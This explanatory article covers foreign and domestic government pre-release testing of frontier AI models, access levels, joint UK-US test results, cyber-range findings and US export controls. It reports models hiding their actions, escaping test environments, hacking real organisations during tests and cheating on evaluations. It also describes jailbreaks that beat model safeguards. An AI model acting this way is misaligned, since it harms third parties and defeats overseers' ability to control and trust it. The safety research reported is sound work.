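# Testing of frontier AI models by foreign governments before release, and the fear that intelligence services will benefit

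## What governments test before a model is released, and on what terms

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI model by someone outside the company that developed it, before the model is released. Private firms and university groups can do this testing, and since 2023 governments have also set up their own offices for it. These offices concentrate on "frontier" models, the most capable of their time, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. American companies make most frontier models, so a government outside the United States that wants early access usually has to ask a foreign company, whose home government may object.

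One objection to foreign testing is that the tester might pass what it learns to its country's intelligence services, which could use the model's hacking skill themselves or stockpile knowledge of its weaknesses. How justified this concern is depends on what the testers do and what developers give them.

### What the testers look for

In the spring of 2026, four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways and, when the chatbot declined, turned to a custom algorithm, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Such an exercise can test whether the model knows enough to help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it keeps refusing when a skilled person tries to get around its refusals.

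Testers also want to know how much a model would help someone break into computer systems. Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, made this concern more prominent. The model was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to a group of vetted institutions to help them find and repair weaknesses before criminals could use them, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The same ability can be used to attack systems, so a government has reason both to fear such a model and to want it.

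Governments also test for loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot readily stop it. In August 2026 Eastern Eye reported that systems under test at AISI had hidden their actions without being told to. By then, models had also broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations, as OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that summer. Those break-outs happened during testing, so a check shortly before release can come too late for this danger.

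Countries test for somewhat different things. When the British government renamed AISI in February 2025, it told the institute not to work on bias or freedom of speech and to add fraud and child sexual abuse material to its work, according to Silicon Republic's *UK's AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus*. The American testers also study whether hostile actors could tamper with the data American companies use to train their systems, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, a profile of the US centre's acting director.

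Governments test models before release because the developer can still change the model at that point, and the government can still warn the people who run hospitals or power grids. After release, a company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but not the answers it has already given, and a company that publishes a model for download cannot get it back. Governments also have a motive that has little to do with safety. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in May 2026, lists among the purposes of its new testing agreements a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", and an intelligence service would want much the same information.

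### Levels of test access

Test access is whatever a developer gives an evaluator so that it can test a model. It comes in degrees.

At the lowest level of access, the tester sends questions to a model on the developer's servers. The tester receives only the answers, and learns what an ordinary customer could get out of the model.

A developer can give testers a reduced-safeguard version of the model, with its refusals and filters weakened or removed. Testers can then learn the model's full capabilities, but they could also keep dangerous answers, such as working attack code.

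Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide it from customers or show only a summary. A tester who can read this reasoning may learn whether the model noticed the test or tried to mislead, but also obtains text that a competitor could use to train its own model.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on examples the tester chooses. It shows what a determined user could get the model to do. It may also give the tester a version fitted to its own purposes, although that version normally stays on the developer's servers.

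The highest level of access is to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A tester with the weights can learn almost anything about what the model can do, and has a copy it can run without the developer for as long as it likes.

This order is rough, because a foreign service that wanted to break into networks would probably get more from a few weeks with a reduced-safeguard version of a strong hacking model than from permission to fine-tune a weak one. More access also often makes for a better test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision), illustrates this with an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake made along the way. His remarks appear in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety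 are reporting*, an Associated Press story from November 2026.

There is little public evidence about which level of access a given government gets. NIST reports that developers "frequently" give its testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Classified testing presumably lets officials ask a model questions they would not show the developer, and it may mean that some models run on government-controlled machines, but NIST gives no details. Business Standard reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and Anthropic spent months negotiating the type and scope of access to Mythos.

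### The testers and their agreements

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and by February 2024 it was reporting that it had started pre-deployment testing. It now reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government announced that it would break up that department. The institute has since moved closer to the prime minister, though two government documents from that month place it in different offices. *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet, assigns responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments. *AI to power change at the heart of government*, a press release issued two days later, names the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which takes in the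 core Cabinet Office functions and the prime minister's own office.

AISI also works with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the national security community, and draws on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Britain and the United States share intelligence with Canada, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance.

AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. He added that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution followed press reports a month earlier that the White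 House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete.

The American counterpart is an office of NIST, within the Commerce Department. A 2023 executive order led to its creation as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. By October 2026 its official name had changed again, to the one in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

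It is not entirely clear whom CAISI answers to. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site. In that report, an unnamed White House official described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and to Sean Cairncross, who heads the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). The two accounts are consistent, but neither has a named source.

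CAISI signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. These were memoranda of understanding, which state what the parties intend to do and are usually not legally binding. Under them, the office was to receive major new models before and after their public release and work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the office also planned to give the companies feedback "in close collaboration" with the British institute, so a foreign tester was part of the American arrangement from the start.

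On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A spokesperson told Axios that the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in force in an updated form (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the announcement came after Mythos had alarmed American officials about AI's power to help hackers. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It also tests models after release, and did not say how many of the evaluations took place before.

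Specialists from other parts of the government may join these evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security. According to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, CAISI's remit includes coordinating with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence community. So a developer that tests only with its home government still deals with an office that has ties to that country's intelligence services.

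Outsiders can check little of this. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, has had no permanent head since the summer and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing frontier models, but had not released it by 10 September.

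In the European Union, the AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the act lets it demand access to a model in order to evaluate it. ENISA, the EU's separate cybersecurity agency, based in Greece, relies on access that developers agree to give. Anthropic proposed access to Mythos in late May 2026, and in September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, though not the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA also has OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to an AFP story in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reports that ENISA received Astra about a week after its release. Strictly, then, neither case counts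 as pre-deployment testing, although "release" is ambiguous for a model like Mythos that only approved organisations may use.

CAISI also evaluates models with published weights, which it can test without the developer giving it access. According to NIST, it evaluated one such model, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

| Tester | Whose models | Before or after release | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
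| CAISI (United States) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Both | Memoranda of understanding of August 2024, since updated |
| CAISI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Both | Agreements of May 2026 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek (V4 Pro) | After | None needed; the weights are public |
| AISI (United Kingdom) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | Before wider release, though not for every model | Voluntary agreements |
| ENISA (European Union) | Anthropic (Mythos 5) | After a limited release | Negotiation with Anthropic |
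| ENISA | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | About a week after | OpenAI's consent |
| AI Office (European Union) | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Mainly after | EU AI Act |

### The question in dispute

People disagree about whether a developer should let foreign governments test its models, and if so, which governments, when and with what level of access. Supporters of allied testing want developers to let a trusted friendly government, especially Britain's, examine models before release alongside the American government. Those who put the home government first would make every foreign tester wait until that government has finished its own review and given its consent. Others hold that any government may require access to a model that a company sells within its borders or that does harm there. Still others would share test findings with foreign governments but not give them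 access to the model.

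## The case for letting an allied government test, and what its tests have found

Supporters of allied testing usually have Britain in mind, because AISI has more money than its American counterpart and the main American developers already work with it. They argue first that the risks cross borders. A San Francisco company can release a model in London on the same day as at home, and anyone abroad can use it to attack British networks. In late November 2026 an AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British welfare benefits, shut millions of claimants out of many online services for days, according to TRT Haber, a Turkish news service. AFP reports in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government and the European Commission. By 1 December the British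 government had not said who attacked the department, so it is hard to tell whether earlier testing of any model would have helped.

British ministers present testing as useful to developers as well as to the public. According to Computer Weekly, Narayan, the AI minister, said in December 2025 that the government works with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". AISI gives a similar account in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, saying that it wants governments to understand the risks and wants to help developers secure their systems.

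Another argument for allied testing is expertise. The AI Security Institute says it has spent thousands of hours on its test suites, which few other governments could match quickly. Anthropic writes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that governments' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system, and how) helps them find weak points. Anthropic benefits from being seen to cooperate, so its praise is weak evidence. Opponents of foreign testing could also quote this passage, since much of a government's knowledge of intelligence analysis comes from its intelligence services.

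Supporters add that two testers will catch more than one, because they bring different tests and different habits.

They can also argue that a foreign institute is less exposed to political pressure in the developer's own country. This argument appears in none of the official statements above, and British officials may have diplomatic reasons to avoid it, but it has some force. The American government funds CAISI and chooses its leaders, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research, while AISI continues to publish unwelcome results about American models. AISI also answers to a government, though, which has changed its remit once and moved it closer to the prime minister. TRT Haber reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, saw the institute's latest findings before his speech on AI on 30 November, a day before the public saw them. Nothing suggests that he influenced them. AISI also depends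 on the developers' consent, so American pressure on them, such as the White House's reported request in September 2026, can affect it too.

### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested two American models together. The British institute, AISI, had already tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and shared its results with the American institute, according to an Anthropic document quoted in Stein-Perlman's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). Stein-Perlman suspected that AISI had only the shallowest access, since Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned it. The American institute signed its own agreement with Anthropic two months later, but it could already draw on British results under the partnership described in UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. That partnership provided for joint tests and shared access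 to models.

In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded version of its June model under the same name. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had tested it during "a limited period of access" and given Anthropic their initial findings before the release. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two then compared methods and interpretations. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes also compared the model with the June version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

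In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on OpenAI's o1. They added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison and left out the safeguard tests. OpenAI had given them an early version without all the protections planned for the public release. That version also had trouble using software tools, so the testers built workarounds, and they warn that a better-adjusted version might score higher.

The published method needs little more than the lowest level of access to either model. The testers' software sent the model a task and a list of tools, then ran the model's commands on a sealed-off practice computer and sent back the results until the model finished or ran out of turns.

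The hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player must find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional competitions. The British institute used 47 challenges, including 32 it had developed privately, partly to reduce the risk that they had appeared in a model's training data. It graded its challenges by the skill they demand. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer, and an "apprentice" has one to three years' experience in security. In both sets, a model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

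| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Hacking, Cybench (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Improving machine-learning programs (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
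| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

These numbers are less precise than they look. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on the British apprentice tasks in November and 46% in December, but that level has only 13 or 14 tasks, so one more success accounts for the difference. The o1 document is also inconsistent about that model, giving 46% in its summary and 36% in its detailed results (the table uses 36%).

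The o1 results give some support to the claim that a second tester is useful. On the American challenges, o1 outperformed every other model and solved three that none of the others could, all in cryptography. On the British challenges, it did no better than the upgraded Sonnet. Someone who saw only the American results could have concluded that o1 was better at hacking in general, when its advantage may have been limited to cryptography.

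Both institutes got round the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a model doesn't refuse it. AISI used a jailbreak it had tuned on the June version, without changing it. On a public set of harmful requests, the model complied 78% of the time at the first attempt, and it complied with 98% of the requests within five attempts. The American institute got the model to comply with most harmful requests by using variants of publicly available jailbreaks.

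On biology, the American institute reported that the upgraded Sonnet, when it could use software tools, did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It matched them at reading tables and did significantly worse on the other three sets of questions. AISI withheld its biology findings for both models.

The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that either model was safe to release, and AISI wrote that it had too little time to find the limits of what o1 could do. In the American half of the test, experts from the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, reviewed records of o1's attempts, so the home government's own testing involved intelligence staff.

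The o1 document seems to have been the last joint assessment of an American model. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, which lists its publications up to late October 2026, includes no later one. In July 2026, the two offices published a joint assessment of the hacking skill of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights, and concluded that it trailed the leading American models.

### What AISI found in 2026

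By 2026 individual challenges were too easy for the best models, so AISI also built "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to control of a company's network. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. AISI published its results in April 2026, within a week of Anthropic announcing the model, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. According to AppSec Adventures (2026), a security blog that summarised the post under the same title, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

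AISI was cautious about its results because the range had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI said that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but that the institute "cannot say for sure" how the model would fare against well-defended ones.

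A few weeks later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete an AISI range, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the hacking ability of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the spring models exceeded that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

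AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The model's task was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weaknesses planted for the model to find, and it had stronger protections, including software that monitors each computer for signs of attack. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

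Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would pass the test. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and a technical fault cut off a twelfth. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

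The result answers part of the doubt AISI left open in April, but several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and AISI had disabled a standard Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords. AISI wrote that this put them in a position of "assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The error matters a good deal because getting in is often a large part of an attack. However, AISI calls its figures "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them.

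The National Cyber Security Centre used the findings the same day. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He expected models with public weights to reach a similar level during 2027. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix known flaws within hours instead of days. A government could not easily have learned this from the public version of the model, which has tighter protections against such use.

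It is less clear that Britain needed the model before its release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI, and OpenAI released it in mid-November. The public warning came about two weeks after the release. British officials may have used the interval to prepare. Narayan said the government had acted on what AISI learned about Mythos in the April tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. But a test that ends a few days before release leaves a developer little time to change anything. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI said of Zero Energy that AISI had tried a pre-release version and that customers got one with stricter protections, but it did not attribute those protections to the test.

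### Whether the second tester found anything new

The best evidence that a second tester is useful would be a flaw that the developer and CAISI both missed, AISI found, and the developer then fixed. Such a case is hard to find in the public record.

The statements that OpenAI and Anthropic made in September 2025 come closest to showing what an allied government's tests have found. American and British government researchers with access to the companies' models found an array of previously unknown weaknesses and attack techniques, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic wrote that the findings helped it strengthen its tools against misuse. NIST attributes the resulting improvements to CAISI's research in partnership with AISI, so it is unclear which government found what.

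OpenAI describes more clearly which agency did what. In May 2025 AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. OpenAI gave it non-public safeguard prototypes, reduced-safeguard versions of models, and internal policy guidance. This was much deeper access than the 2024 tests needed, and OpenAI treated the work as ongoing instead of tying it to one release. CAISI meanwhile examined the security of AI agents. LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*, a secondary summary, reports that OpenAI fixed a set of problems, apparently found by CAISI, within one business day. So the fastest recorded fix seems to have come from the home government's testing, while the improvements from AISI's biological work are described only in general terms.

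AISI has itself found weaknesses in companies' safeguards. In February 2026 it published "Boundary Point Jailbreaking", an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, against the best-defended systems. Publication does not show that a developer then fixed the weakness, but there is some evidence that outside discoveries have a lasting effect. OpenAI says it checked GPT-6 Astra against the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, so a weakness that an outsider reports once can help protect later models.

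AISI's tests of dangerous abilities, as opposed to weak safeguards, are most comparable to those of Irregular, a private security firm. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In AISI's later tests, the same model took over a hardened network 11 times. The results may not conflict, because AISI's range had a set-up error and no defenders. Still, a government that had read only Irregular's assessment would have underestimated the risk to networks like AISI's.

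OpenAI had reported a perfect score for Astra on a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It then built a private test from newer flaws, and the model discovered two that nobody had known about. OpenAI had also rated both Astra models "Critical", its highest level of concern for hacking ability. News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers thought their results supported that rating. In this case, then, AISI confirmed the developer's judgement. That is a smaller achievement than catching something OpenAI had missed, but it has some value because AISI, unlike OpenAI, does not sell the model.

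Outsiders cannot tell whether AISI caught anything that CAISI missed, because CAISI has published little about its work on Mythos or Astra. CAISI may know everything that AISI knows about these models, or it may have overlooked most of it. AISI does not publish everything either, so outsiders also cannot tell what it missed. Claims that a foreign tester is redundant or indispensable therefore rest on guesses about what the American testers found.

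Supporters have to weigh these benefits against an incident in AISI's own testing. AISI reports that in 2026 it gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and that in 10 of those runs an agent took harmful action on the live internet against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which it did not do for Zero Energy, and the developers' filters against misuse were off. It stopped the activity within about an hour of discovering it, and conceded that its own choices had "to some degree" made the behaviour possible, according to CyberScoop. AISI learned something from the incident, since the models behaved in new and possibly deceptive ways. But the developers had already caused similar incidents in their own tests, and each additional tester given a model with reduced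 safeguards creates another place where this can happen.

### The complaint about duplicate tests

In 2023 and 2024, when governments were setting up their first testing offices, developers complained, with some justification, that separate tests in each country would make them repeat the same work. OpenAI says it had to do "bespoke work" to give AISI access to its safeguards. Some of the 2024 testing did overlap. Both institutes used HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, to test Sonnet's safeguards, and both concluded that a determined user could get past them.

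Governments have tried to reduce the repetition. In November 2023, 11 countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American institute ran several of its 2024 tests on Inspect, a software framework that AISI had built and made public, so the two institutes could at least share tools. AISI described the tests of the upgraded Sonnet as "separate but complementary", and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) repeated the phrase. That description fits the hacking tests, where the two institutes used different challenges, better than it fits the safeguard tests.

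Repeating some tests is also good science, because results for AI agents depend heavily on how the tester sets up the test. AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and separately that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. One office can easily get such things wrong without noticing, and AISI's review of Zero Energy missed the error that let the models in. A second office with its own methods might find such mistakes if the two compare results.

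This defence is stronger for two testers than for ten. Each additional tester raises the developer's costs and the risk of an accident, and is probably less likely to find something new. Most governments could not offer what AISI does in return. In April 2026 Germany's cybersecurity agency was talking to Anthropic about Mythos but could not test it, and The Decoder attributed Europe's exclusion largely to its lack of an institute that could work at the developers' technical level. On this view, only a few foreign governments should test models, and the others would rely on partners. AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with Australia's institute.

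The delay from a second tester depends on whether the tests overlap or run one after the other. In 2024 the two institutes each tested the models before release and reported together, so the second probably added little delay. If foreign testers had to wait for the home government to finish, the developer would have to delay the release or go ahead without a foreign test first.

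## The case for the home government testing first

The Trump administration says allied governments may test American models, but only after the US government has tested them. A senior official told Politico in September 2026 that the White House wanted to review new models and make sure that US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

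A model like Mythos can find flaws that even a program's maker doesn't know about, which security specialists call zero-days. Until the maker writes a repair and the program's users install it, anyone else who knows about a flaw can use it to break in. If the American government gets the model a few weeks early, it can search its own networks for flaws and repair them while hardly anyone outside can find the same ones. Each additional government that gets the model in those weeks adds people and computers from which the findings could leak, and its intelligence services may have their own uses for them.

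The official also told Politico that the rule applied "because they're American companies". In that remark the official asserted a right without giving a reason for it, but a reason is easy to supply. If criminals use a model built in San Francisco against American hospitals, Americans will blame their own government, so it has a claim to see the model early. British ministers could say the same about British hospitals, but the developers aren't in their jurisdiction.

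The argument about repairs justifies less than the administration has sometimes done. It supports letting the US government test first, with foreign testers getting their turn later. It doesn't support keeping a model for Americans only, because repairs come to an end. Defenders of that restriction must also argue that foreigners would misuse the model or let an enemy get it, which is harder to say about Britain than about Russia. Those who want the US government to decide who comes next must show that officials choose partners better than the developer would. Officials may well do so, since they have intelligence about who is likely to leak or steal, but they also have political reasons to favour some governments over others. Between June and October 2026 the administration acted on all three positions at one time or another.

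### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it he promised an "America First cybersecurity effort" and dealt with software repairs before turning to the testing of AI models. He gave the officials in charge of classified, military and civilian federal networks 30 days to make defending those networks a priority. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.

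The order creates a category for new models called the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models belong in it based on their hacking ability, with the help of classified benchmarks. The developer of such a model can give the federal government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to select those partners. The government had reportedly wanted 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

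All of this is voluntary. The order states that its section on new models authorises no mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also doesn't mention foreign governments. The trusted partners are meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which seems to describe a bank or a power company better than a testing institute. A developer could have concluded either that AISI was a partner and had to wait its turn, or that the order didn't apply to AISI because it was a tester.

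The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme will miss models if major developers stay out of it, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could attract attackers. The administration's case for keeping foreign testers back rests partly on the danger of leaks, which also exists at home.

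### The export-control directive

Ten days after the order, the administration used compulsion. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

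The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would not confirm this when members of Congress asked him in July. He told them the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

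On Friday 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted by News Times. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

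The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States because the law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as sending it to that person's home country, which is called a deemed export. The ban therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for two weeks, including the Americans the directive still allowed to use them.

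Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department does this through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company. Reuters saw the letter and reported that officials feared military intelligence in "countries of concern" would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

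Mayer Brown, a law firm, concedes that the fear has a factual basis, given reports of the models' hacking ability. But it finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner because of a risk from a few countries.

Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code, and Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, bases its argument on the fact that someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer and never sees the weights. The department could reply that a foreign company might train its own model on enough of those answers, which is known as distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object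 code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The essay accepts that giving a foreigner the weights probably would count as releasing technology. The American government would have a strong legal case if it stopped a developer from handing weights to AISI, but a much weaker one if AISI only sent questions to a model on American servers.

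More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts soon signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what facts supported his finding and whether he had followed the legal process for controlling a new technology. Rep. Liccardo's office published their questions as the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Kessler later told Congress that an "is informed" letter did not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets.

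The department backed down in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. All the organisations were American, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, it said, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised government partners earlier and wider access to future models, staff to help them test and computing power for their research. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke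 its commitments.

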